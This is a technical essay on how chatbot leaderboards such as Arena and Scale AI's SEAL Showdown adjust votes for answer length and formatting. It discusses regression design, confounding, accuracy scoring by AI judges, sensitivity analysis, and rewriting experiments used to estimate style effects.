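Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies style control to votes from the company's chat application. Users talk to a model of their choice, and the application sometimes invites them to compare that model's next answer with another model's. They can decline before they see either answer, and they learn the models' names only after voting. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer.

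Before any adjustment, the left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures do not add up to 100% because users could also call the answers equally good or equally bad. If the two sides are otherwise alike, the longer answer won about 77% of the decisive votes, or 1.2 logits. This figure combines the effect of length with the strength of the models that tend to write longer answers.

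Scale AI's regression includes the differences between the two answers in tokens, Markdown elements and loading time, plus terms for the left-hand position and for the model the user was already talking to. It uses the raw difference in tokens, so 20 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. Scale AI found that preference increased with length, formatting and loading time. It published each model's rank under each adjustment, but not the style coefficients.

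| Model | No style control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the adjustment for length. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the adjustment for formatting, because it did not consistently produce Markdown through the API, which Scale AI used without further instructions.

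Among answers of similar length and formatting, those that took longer to load won more often, even though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that the regression may be missing some other difference between the answers. A model that works longer on a hard question may give a better answer. If unmeasured quality can make delay look attractive, it can also make length look attractive, and that error would be harder to notice because people already expect voters to like longer answers.

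### How Arena applies style control now

Style control seems to be the default on Arena's text leaderboard. The clearest evidence in Arena's own documents is that the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an exception for the Search leaderboard, which went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by default in August 2025 because style had different effects on search answers than on ordinary chat. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores, also labels the style-controlled text ranking of October 28, 2026 as the "default view". Arena still publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment.

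It is less clear which attributes the current regression includes. Arena's *FAQ* mentions only "additional features". When LMArena released Arena-Rank, the software behind its rankings, it described a general extension for such features but didn't list them. Chen and colleagues planned to add their tone adjustment to every category, but neither document confirms that it became part of the default. Arena has clearly tied only length, headers, bold and lists to its general style-controlled ranking.

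The same method now also corrects for biases other than style. Since May 2026, the leaderboards have included votes from ordinary one-model chats that Arena converts into comparisons partway through. Arena noticed that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It added one column to the regression for each bias.

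### What drawing models at random identifies

Chiang and colleagues call Arena's votes "anonymous, randomized battles". Arena does not have to draw all models equally often. Under LMArena's (2025) policy, a new model had five times the usual sampling weight until it had 3,000 votes, and the top ten models had three times the usual weight. Random assignment still prevents a model from getting more than its share of easy prompts or generous voters, and anonymity means that a voter who dislikes a company has to guess which answer came from its model in order to vote against it.

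This makes the ordinary ranking easy to interpret. If model A leads model B by 0.4 logits, the lead comes from differences in their answers, which may include length and formatting.

Because Arena draws models at random, length cannot be a confounder of a model's lead, although Li and colleagues describe it as one. A confounder would have to influence which model is drawn, and an answer's length is set only after the draw. Length is instead a mediator, since the model writes a long answer and the voter reacts to its length. Style control is meant to estimate the part of a model's lead that does not pass through length and formatting, which epidemiologists call a controlled direct effect. Random draws alone do not identify this effect, because length can still be correlated with unmeasured quality.

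### Where the length coefficient comes from

Suppose model A always wrote 600 tokens and model B always wrote 400, and A won 60% of their votes, a lead of 0.4 logits. The length difference would be 0.2 in every vote, so the regression would need only to satisfy

$$(\beta_A - \beta_B) + 0.2\,\gamma = 0.4$$

Model A could be 0.4 logits stronger with length having no effect, or the two models could be equally strong with a length coefficient of 2. A million more votes would not help distinguish between these explanations.

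The regression can separate the two only because a model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next. For moderate differences, LMSYS's fraction is close to half the difference in the logarithms of the two lengths:

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln a - \ln b)$$

The right-hand side splits into the difference between the two models' average log lengths and each answer's departure from its model's average in a particular vote. The model coefficients can absorb the first part completely, so the length coefficient is estimated from votes in which a model wrote more or less than usual, compared with its opponent.

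Chance causes some of this variation, because a chatbot given the same prompt twice will usually write two different answers. Much of the rest relates to content. When one model refuses a request and the other fulfils it, the refusal is usually shorter and often loses. Such votes raise the length coefficient even if voters don't care about length. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as a possible extra column but did not include one in its first version.

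The regression estimates the length coefficient from answers that are longer or shorter than a model's usual, but the style-controlled ranking uses it to adjust for differences in the models' usual lengths. Readers may value a long answer from a model that writes at length only when a question calls for it, and gain nothing from the extra length of a model that always writes at length. The regression assumes that an extra unit of length has the same effect on votes in both cases.

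### Why the draw is not an instrument for length

Arena draws models at random, and some models write longer answers than others, so the draw randomly changes answer length. The draw would be a valid instrumental variable for length if it affected votes only through length. In that case, dividing the difference in win rates between two models by the difference in their average lengths would give the effect of length.

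Say models A, B and C all face the same rival.

| Model | Average length | Win rate against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 tokens | 60% |
| B | 400 tokens | 50% |
| C | 300 tokens | 58% |

Going from B to A adds 200 tokens and 10 percentage points, so 100 extra tokens appear to add 5 points. Going from C to B adds 100 tokens but subtracts 8 points. The estimates contradict each other because the models also differ in knowledge, reasoning and everything else their developers worked on, and drawing a different model changes all of these at once. Agreement between many pairs would not prove much either, because if developers' better models also tend to be wordier, most pairs could give the same wrong estimate.

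A coefficient for left-hand position can measure how position affects votes, because Arena's software decides which answer appears on the left, and moving an answer does not change its text. To measure the effect of length in the same way, Arena would have to assign lengths as well as models.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that "our analysis is still observational" and say they plan to run randomized trials of length and Markdown. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about their results for tone.

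### One price for every kind of length

Even if the average effect of length were estimated perfectly, style control would treat some models unfairly, because it makes the same adjustment for length whatever the extra words contain. For example, suppose an informative model and a padding model both give answers one unit longer than those of a terse model. The informative model adds advice that voters value at 0.4 logits, while the padding model adds words that voters neither like nor dislike. Without the extra text, all three would be equally strong. If the two longer models supply most of the variation in length, in equal amounts, the regression will estimate a length coefficient of about 0.2.

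| Lead over the terse model, in logits | Informative model | Padding model |
|---|---|---|
| In the votes | 0.4 | 0 |
| After style control | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| If it left out the extra text | 0 | 0 |

Style control halves the informative model's lead, even though that lead came from its advice. It also puts the padding model 35 points behind the terse one, even though voters like the two equally and would still do so if the padding were removed. The gap between the two longer models stays at 0.4 logits because style control subtracts the same amount from both.

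Whether the informative model should keep its full lead depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing a chatbot probably wants the useful advice to count, so the uncontrolled ranking suits them better. A developer who wants to know whether a new model has improved beyond writing longer answers may prefer the controlled ranking, but will still need to check what the extra words contain.

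## Regressions that also measure accuracy, the prompt and the user

Arena's regression includes no measure of what an answer says, so it adjusts for length in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. An obvious improvement is to add a score for each answer's quality. Fradkin and colleagues did this with their 128,317 Arena votes, from two public releases covering June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. They also let the weight of each style attribute vary with the prompt and the voter.

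### Adding an accuracy score

A language model, GLM 5.2, read each prompt with one answer at a time and scored the answer from 0 to 10. Its instructions were to judge only whether the answer was correct and to ignore style, length, tone and helpfulness. A 10 means every checkable claim is right and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up. For creative prompts with nothing to check, the model scored internal consistency and whether the answer followed the instructions. The average score was 7.5, and 40% of answers got a 10.

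The regression gives every answer a value in logits:

$$V = \beta + \gamma^\top z - a\,L(r)$$

Here β is the coefficient of the model that wrote the answer (one of 105), z contains the answer's thirteen style attributes, and γ contains their coefficients. The accuracy score is r, and L(r) is the loss from scoring r instead of 10. The weight a measures how much a voter cares about accuracy, and it averages 1. Fradkin and colleagues estimate the loss separately for each score, so a fall from 4 to 3 can add more loss than a fall from 10 to 9. The win rate is the logistic function of the difference between two answers' values, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A "both bad" vote counts as choosing a third option.

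Each style coefficient is an average plus one part that depends on the prompt and another that depends on the voter. For the prompt's part, a program turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A method called partial least squares then reduces the embedding to the three scores that best predict how winning answers differ in style from losing ones. The voter's part follows a bell curve centred on zero, whose width the regression estimates.

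### Length and formatting beside accuracy

The table gives the results for a voter with average tastes and an average prompt. In each row, the two answers are equal on every other variable in the regression.

| Difference between the answers | Logits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 60% |
| Contains a table | 0.16 | 54% |
| One standard deviation easier to read | 0.11 | 53% |
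| Contains emoji | 0.10 | 52% |
| One standard deviation more bold text | 0.06 | 51% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 1.0 | 73% |

Fradkin and colleagues use the logarithm of the token count, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies an answer's length by a fixed factor. Based on the range of lengths in their sample, and assuming the logarithms roughly follow a bell curve, that factor is a little more than three. Doubling an answer's length would then add about 0.23 logits, which raises its win rate from 50% to 56%. Arena's own length coefficient implies a win rate of 52% or 57%, depending on how its scale is interpreted.

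Formatting matters much less. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text, or 27 spans, barely changes the win rate, and the coefficients for headers and lists are 0.03 or less.

By these estimates, extra length can outweigh a small error but not a large one. An answer with a score of 7 that was three times as long as a perfect rival would win slightly more than half the time. With a score of 3, it would win about 29% of the time.

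### Differences between prompts and voters

The effect of length depends on the prompt. When the second prompt score rises by one standard deviation, the longer answer's win rate rises from 60% to 66%. The first score is highest for prompts whose winning answers are long and heavily formatted. When it rises by one standard deviation, the length coefficient increases by 0.16 logits and the effect of inaccuracy shrinks by 42%, so a perfect answer beats one that scored 7 only 54% of the time. Voters may care less about errors on these prompts, or the judge may be worse at finding them.

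Voters also disagree with each other, more about formatting than about length. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers, while 42% prefer answers without tables and 46% dislike emoji.

These percentages come from a fitted curve, not from observing the same people repeatedly. The regression treats every vote as if it came from a new person, so if someone wants a short answer today and a long one tomorrow, that change counts as a difference between users. The 9% also depends partly on the assumed shape, because a bell curve with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.30 has to extend below zero.

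The estimates also depend heavily on how researchers measure length. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed the same two releases with a similar regression, but used the number of tokens instead of its logarithm and had no accuracy scores. Three versions of the regression gave very different length coefficients, in logits per standard deviation (about 1,200 tokens).

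| Version | Average length coefficient | Standard deviation across voters |
|---|---|---|
| Same tastes for everyone | 0.086 | – |
| Tastes vary by voter | 0.491 | 1.176 |
| Tastes vary by voter and prompt | 0.694 | 1.098 |

The coefficient on length grew eightfold although Caoui added no information about the quality of the answers. This is probably because some pairs differ by thousands of tokens. The first regression gives every voter the same coefficient, and a large one would imply that the longer answer in such a pair almost always wins. Longer answers don't win that often, so the estimate is small. When the coefficient can vary between voters, its average can be large even if many voters reject very long answers.

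Caoui's third version and the estimate of Fradkin and colleagues give similar win rates only for answers of ordinary length. These win rates are again for a voter with average tastes and an average prompt, and are based on the approximate standard deviations above.

| Lengths compared | Using the logarithm of tokens | Using the number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens against 50 | 56% | 51% |
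| 800 against 400 | 56% | 56% |
| 3,200 against 1,600 | 56% | 72% |

The third version also implies that about 26% of voters prefer shorter answers on an average prompt, nearly three times the share that Fradkin and colleagues found. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many people like short answers. Both studies find that tastes for formatting differ more between voters than between prompts. Caoui finds that tables help most when people want information or practical guidance and can hurt an answer to a writing request. Length has a positive coefficient in every kind of task.

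If tastes differ this much, each voter might rank models differently. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared it with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.04 when they used the Bradley–Terry model, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

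Random error probably explains much of this. Users had submitted 59 prompts on average, and there were 20 models, so each model appeared in about six of a user's votes. Six votes would give a standard error of about 0.8 logits, or 140 leaderboard points, in a model's estimated strength, even if its opponents were equally strong and their strengths were already known. With the same votes, Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and move it a little after each vote, gave an average correlation of 0.43. The users' tastes were the same in both calculations, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 must come from the method. Simulating 115 voters who all share the overall ranking would show how low the correlation falls by chance. The study also examined the writing style of the users' prompts, not of the answers, so it doesn't estimate the effect of answer length.

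### Did the accuracy score change the length coefficient?

The most useful comparison would be between two regressions that differ only in whether they include the accuracy score, but Fradkin and colleagues do not report one. Their simplest regression has only model coefficients, and the next adds style and accuracy together. Adding both improves predictions for votes set aside for testing, but this doesn't show how much including accuracy changes the estimate for length.

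The same gap affects the finding about stronger models. When the regression includes only model coefficients, a model that scores ten points higher on an index of benchmarks has, on average, a coefficient 0.25 logits higher. When the regression also includes style and accuracy, the difference falls to 0.11. About half of the advantage of more capable models therefore seems to come from answers that are more accurate, better presented or both. To judge whether style control penalizes these models unfairly, we would need to separate the effect of accuracy from that of presentation.

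The regression already has model coefficients, which account for better models writing longer answers. The effect of adding accuracy on the length coefficient therefore depends on whether a model's longer answers are more accurate than its shorter ones. They could easily be less accurate, because a long answer makes more claims and all of them must be right for it to score 10. One of the paper's examples of a perfect score is the answer "3" to a question about the cube root of 27. If extra length brings extra errors, leaving accuracy out would hide part of the length effect, and adding it would raise the coefficient.

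### What an accuracy score leaves out

All three honey answers from the first section would probably get a 10 for accuracy. The padded answer and the fuller one would then get the same score, so if voters prefer the fuller answer, the regression attributes that preference to its length.

Longer answers tend to be more complete and useful. Caoui describes the length coefficient as a mixture of a taste for longer answers and a taste for the completeness and accuracy that go with them. The coefficient of 0.39 from Fradkin and colleagues is still a mixture, but with some of the accuracy removed. It is therefore not a content-fixed effect. It is not quite a total effect either, because it also includes usefulness that did not come from the extra length.

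In Caoui's study, the split between capability and style depends on how length is classified. Caoui calculated from the estimates that users gained 38% more from the models available in July 2025 than from those of July 2024, if people pick the best model for each prompt. Better model capabilities accounted for 61% of that gain, and style for the rest. This split counts length as style, and the average answer had grown from 563 tokens to 995. If the longer answers were more complete, some of the gain attributed to style belongs to capability, so Caoui repeated the calculation with length counted as capability.

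Treating a coefficient of this kind as causal can be misleading, and links are an example. Fradkin and colleagues wrote instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro based on the tastes of simulated users, such as a request for concise answers or for tables. By their estimates, a user would prefer the resulting answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time, and links account for 42% of the predicted gain. In the answers people originally voted on, a model usually added a link because it had a relevant page. A model that adds links on request may invent them, and the regression gives a broken link the same value as a working one. No people judged the new answers, so the 68% does not test the coefficients.

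### Errors in the accuracy score

The adjustment is incomplete even for accuracy, because the scores contain mistakes. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, score the answers from 1,400 votes. They grouped the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10), and weighted the sample to represent all the votes. The two judges put an answer in the same group 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60. Agreement was good on high scores and poor on middle ones. Of the answers that the first judge scored in the middle, Claude rated only 46% middle, 37% high and 17% low.

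The effect of such errors follows from the omitted-variable formula, in which leaving out quality biases the style coefficient by δλ, the effect of quality times its slope on style. Now add a score m, equal to true quality q plus random error e. Among answers of the same style, only part of the variation in m reflects q. Call this share ρ, the reliability of the score. The style coefficient is then approximately

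$$\gamma + \delta\lambda(1-\rho)$$

The more reliable the score, the more of the bias it removes, from none when the reliability ρ is 0 to all of it when ρ is 1. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.76 in the unweighted sample. If their errors were independent and equally large, ρ would also be 0.76, and the bias of 0.4 logits in the earlier example would fall to about 0.1.

The correlation of 0.76 is only a rough guide. Fradkin and colleagues deliberately chose many answers that were hard to score, which probably lowers it, but two language models may also make the same mistakes, which would raise it. Disagreement between the judges was not significantly related to length in general, but it was more common when a prompt exceeded 2,000 characters or an answer exceeded 6,000 (27% against 17%).

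A judge that favoured long answers would give them higher accuracy scores than they deserved, and the regression would then attribute some of length's effect on votes to accuracy. The judge's instructions to ignore length reduce this risk, but checking its scores against a second language model would not reveal the bias if both models shared it.

### How strong would the missing quality have to be?

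No score captures everything voters value, so a researcher can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong the missing part would have to be to change the conclusion. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) describes the bias from a missing variable as its impact times its imbalance. Here the impact is how much the missing quality affects votes (δ in the earlier formula), and the imbalance is how much more of that quality the longer answer has (λ).

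Suppose that one standard deviation of unmeasured quality is worth 0.5 logits, and that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 0.3 standard deviations more of it. The length coefficient then falls to

$$0.39 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.24$$

and the win rate of the longer answer falls from 60% to 56%. Other assumptions give other results.

| Value of quality, in logits | Imbalance of 0.1 | Imbalance of 0.3 | Imbalance of 0.5 |
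|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | 58% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 52% | 47% |

As before, the calculation is only approximate for votes. Someone who wants the total effect should subtract only the quality that did not come from the extra length.

From the published distribution of accuracy scores and their losses, one standard deviation in the value of judged accuracy is roughly 0.8 logits for an average voter. By comparison, an impact of 0.5 for completeness and usefulness together is modest, and 1.0 is not absurd. The imbalance is harder to guess. To eliminate the length effect, it would have to reach 0.78 if the impact is 0.5, but only 0.39 if the impact is 1.0.

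Cinelli and Hazlett also offer a summary that needs no units for the missing variable. They express its strength as the share of the remaining variation that it would explain, first in the treatment (here length) and then in the outcome (here votes). The robustness value is the share that would eliminate the estimate if it were the same for both:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

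where f is the coefficient divided by its standard error and then by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which is close to the number of observations. Dividing by the square root stops a large sample from making an estimate look safe from confounding merely because it is precise.

The length coefficient of 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.01 and comes from 115,396 votes, so f is about 0.115 and the robustness value is about 11%. A missing quality would therefore have to explain about 11% of the remaining variation in both length and votes to account for the whole effect, or about 6% to account for half of it. By the same calculation, length itself explains only about 1.3% of the remaining variation in votes. Because the published standard error is rounded, the robustness value could be anywhere from 7% to 20%. The formula was also built for linear regression.

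Researchers can sometimes judge how much bias a missing variable could plausibly cause by comparing it with one they have measured. For instance, they might argue that completeness is no more closely related to length and votes than accuracy is. Cinelli and Hazlett show how to turn such a claim into a limit on the bias. Doing this for Arena's votes would require the relation between accuracy and length within pairs of answers, which Fradkin and colleagues do not report. The assumption also seems too generous for completeness, since making an answer more complete usually means adding material.

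### Clinicians who rate the answers they compare

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two anonymous answers to a clinical question. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. The answers they preferred were longer on average.

Elhassan and colleagues fitted separate logistic regressions to 5,168 comparisons with complete data, each using a different group of features. They compared the regressions by pseudo-R², which measures how much better a regression predicts the choices than a coin flip would.

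| Differences included | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusals and advice to seek further care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues call the second group "surface" features and conclude that they explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does. The label is misleading, because an answer that leaves out a necessary test is worse, and clinicians rated completeness and clarity themselves. The study doesn't report a regression with length alone, so length's contribution could be large or close to zero.

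The groups also overlap heavily. The first two figures add up to 1.139, but all the features together reach only 0.731. Adding length, clarity and completeness to the safety ratings improves the fit by at most 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the other group improves it by about 0.14. The remaining 0.41, more than half of the total, could be credited to either group. Clinicians who rate an answer as accurate usually also rate it as clear and complete.

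The clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered less accurate. They gave the chosen answer a lower accuracy rating in 2.1% of comparisons, the same rating in 36.9% and a higher one in 61.0%. When the ratings differed, the more accurate answer won 97% of the time. On Arena, the answer with the higher score from the AI judge won only 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Clinicians are more likely than most Arena voters to notice a medical error, but the difference probably also reflects who gave the ratings. The Arena judge never saw the vote, whereas the clinicians rated the answers they were choosing between, and someone who already prefers an answer may rate it higher on everything.

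Such ratings are therefore risky as control variables. If a long answer looks more thorough than it is, a clinician may both choose it and rate it as more complete. A regression that holds the completeness rating constant would then remove part of length's effect on the choice.

Clinicians in this study found serious accuracy problems in 50% of the longer answers and 24% of the shorter ones. Harder cases probably explain some of this gap, since accuracy failures also rose from 24% for short case descriptions to 39% for long ones. These percentages combine answers to different cases, so they do not show whether the longer of two answers to the same case was usually less accurate. If it was, a regression that omits accuracy would understate how much clinicians favour length.

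## How a rewriting experiment is built, and how rewrites go wrong

In a rewriting experiment, researchers change an answer's length directly, so they don't have to measure everything else that normally varies with length. The result then depends on how well the rewriter, usually a language model, keeps everything else the same.

### From a sample of answers to an estimate

Researchers first sample prompts and answers from the population they want to describe, such as English-language prompts on Arena. The sample should include both long answers to shorten and short answers to lengthen, because the two effects can differ.

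A program or a language model then rewrites each answer to change one attribute. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". They recommend reading the results and revising the instruction until the rewrites look right. For example, GPT-4o often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them, so they told it not to answer them. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews, and then rewriting the rewrites, cost only about $60.

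Next, the researchers check each rewrite. A script can confirm that the length or the number of headers has changed. Confirming that the content has stayed the same requires careful reading by a person or a machine, and is much less reliable.

Researchers should randomize which pairs each rater sees and which version appears on the left. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with replies to people wondering whether they were in the wrong. Each participant judged five cases drawn at random from 100, with the original reply and its rewrite side by side in random order. Participants gave their own verdict on each case before they saw the replies. At the end, they had to recall one of the situations, which helped the researchers screen out inattentive participants.

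Raters can compare the two versions directly, or they can see one version, chosen at random, next to an answer from another model. The direct comparison needs fewer votes, but showing two nearly identical texts side by side draws attention to their differences. The comparison with another model's answer is closer to what an Arena voter sees.

In the direct design, the estimate is the share of votes won by the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half a win. The log-odds of that share give the effect in logits.

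### How many votes it takes

A test has 80% power if it would detect a real difference four times out of five. To tell a win rate of p from 50% with this power, at the usual 5% significance level, a direct comparison needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent votes. The last column below gives the total for the other design, in which each version faces an equally strong rival.

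| True win rate | Logits | Votes, direct comparison | Votes, each version against a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 195 | 775 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 780 | 3,130 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 | 19,600 |

Halving the distance between the win rate and 50% quadruples the number of votes needed to detect the effect. An experiment on length could be fairly small if the effect is as large as the regressions suggest. An experiment on emoji would need thousands of votes, because the regression by Fradkin and colleagues put their win rate at 52%.

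These figures assume independent votes, but votes on the same pair tend to agree. If a rewrite happens to introduce a mistake, most people who judge it may vote against it. When each pair gets m votes, and the correlation between votes on the same pair is ρ, then n votes carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose 100 pairs get ten votes each and ρ is 0.2. The 1,000 votes are then worth only 357. Recruiting more raters for the same pairs could never raise this above 500, which is too few to detect a win rate of 55%, so the researchers would need more prompts. At the same correlation, the three judgments that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected on each of 100 pairs per attribute would be worth 214 independent votes.

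Votes from the same rater are also related, because some people tend to like short answers. Researchers can allow for both by clustering the standard errors by prompt and rater. They add the variance clustered by prompt to the variance clustered by rater, then subtract the part counted twice.

### What else a rewrite changes

An off-target change is any change other than the intended one. Some are harmless, but others alter what the text claims. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers. Another model then compared the certainty of each paraphrase with that of its source, and its judgments matched the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original, and most models raised certainty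 more often than they lowered it. Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty reduced the average share of paraphrases with changed certainty only from 50.6% to 40.1%.

A rewrite can also reverse a claim, which is worse than dropping a "may". In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, told to edit only the grammar, reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Across the essays, meaning shifted most when the models had to complete or expand a draft, but it also shifted when they were told to make minimal edits. The models also received an expert's feedback on each draft, which may have led them to change the substance.

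In a human study reported in *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), raters generally accepted reordered sentences and different words but strongly penalized subtle changes of fact.

*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate AI judges, concludes that some error can remain but should be small relative to the intended change. This is harder for attributes with weak effects. If extra bold text really adds 0.06 logits, an accidental improvement in wording that adds another 0.06 doubles the estimate.

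### How reliable are the checks?

Researchers often have a language model check that rewrites kept the original meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested such checks by planting one known error in each of 80 passages, such as changing "some streams" to "all streams". One version of each passage contained only that change, while in another a language model also reworded everything around the altered sentence. Four AI judges compared both versions with the original and decided whether each was acceptable as a purely stylistic rewrite. They then judged the reworded version again using a checklist that included qualifications, frequency and causal claims.

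| Judge | Approved the error alone | Approved it in a reworded passage | Approved the same passage with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Every judge should have rejected every passage. The judges missed far more errors when the surrounding words had also changed, as happens in a rewriting experiment. In one case DeepSeek mentioned the shift from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the passage.

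The checklist helped a lot, but Kaliutau did not test how often it leads judges to reject good paraphrases. If judges reject many, the remaining sample may contain mostly simple answers, and the result may not apply to other answers. Human checkers are imperfect too. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) notes that people often disagree on whether a rewrite preserves the meaning.

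### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues try to make off-target changes cancel instead of trying to prevent every one. Their method, RATE, estimates the effect of an attribute on the score R that a reward model gives to an answer. For an answer y to a prompt x, w = 1 if y has the attribute and w = 0 if it doesn't.

The naive estimate is the difference between the average scores of existing answers with and without the attribute:

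$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i, y_i)$$

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of answers in the two groups. Like a raw tally of how often longer answers win, this includes the effect of everything that goes with the attribute.

The other two estimates use rewrites. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of the answer y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it (the notation omits the prompt). Each answer contributes one difference in score, and each estimate is the average of these differences.

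| Estimate | If the original has the attribute | If the original lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

A single rewrite compares an original text with a machine-edited one. A double rewrite compares two machine-edited texts, so an improvement GPT-4o makes every time should appear in both.

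Reber and colleagues illustrate this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that start with one, including a review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

| Version | Opening | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It wsa great to see | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Great to see | No | −5.6 |
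| Rewrite of the rewrite | It was great to see | Yes | −5.6 |

GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked, so the single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward model's score. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 because neither of the versions it compares has typos.

### When the errors cancel

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may miss some typos, but it must be equally likely to fix them when adding the attribute and when removing it. The second is additivity, which means that an off-target change shifts the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the attribute. For example, correcting a typo must raise the score of a long answer as much as that of a short one.

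Under additivity, the score is the sum of a part g, which depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting never touches, and a part h, which depends on the features ξ that rewriting may alter by accident. For an answer that originally had the attribute, the double rewrite gives

$$[g(1) + h(\xi'')] - [g(0) + h(\xi')]$$

where ξ′ and ξ″ are the accidental features after one rewrite and after two. If rewriting in either direction produces the same distribution of these features, the two h terms have the same average. The expected difference is then g(1) − g(0), the effect of the attribute. The same argument works for answers that originally lacked it.

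Reber and colleagues' theorem also makes the mild technical assumptions that scores are bounded and that the prompts and answers are independent draws from one population. The average of the differences is then unbiased, and its typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. They present the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer under some conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular rewriter meets those conditions.

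### Tests on reward models

To test the method, Reber and colleagues built data sets in which they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the vowel example, they raised the share of misspelled words step by step. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more and more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

A second test, of length, replaced the reward model with a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, whose output should barely depend on length. It used samples, drawn from about 9,000 reviews at a time, in which longer reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the naive estimate rose sharply. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

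The true effect of helpfulness on a real reward model was unknown, but it should not have depended on how strongly helpfulness and complexity were correlated in the sample. The naive estimate rose with that correlation, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to ordinary data and found that, for each reward model, the naive estimate of the length effect was much larger than the double-rewrite estimate. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artifact of naive comparisons. The developers of one model had tried to reduce length bias, and the double-rewrite estimates suggest that they reduced it less than the naive estimates imply.

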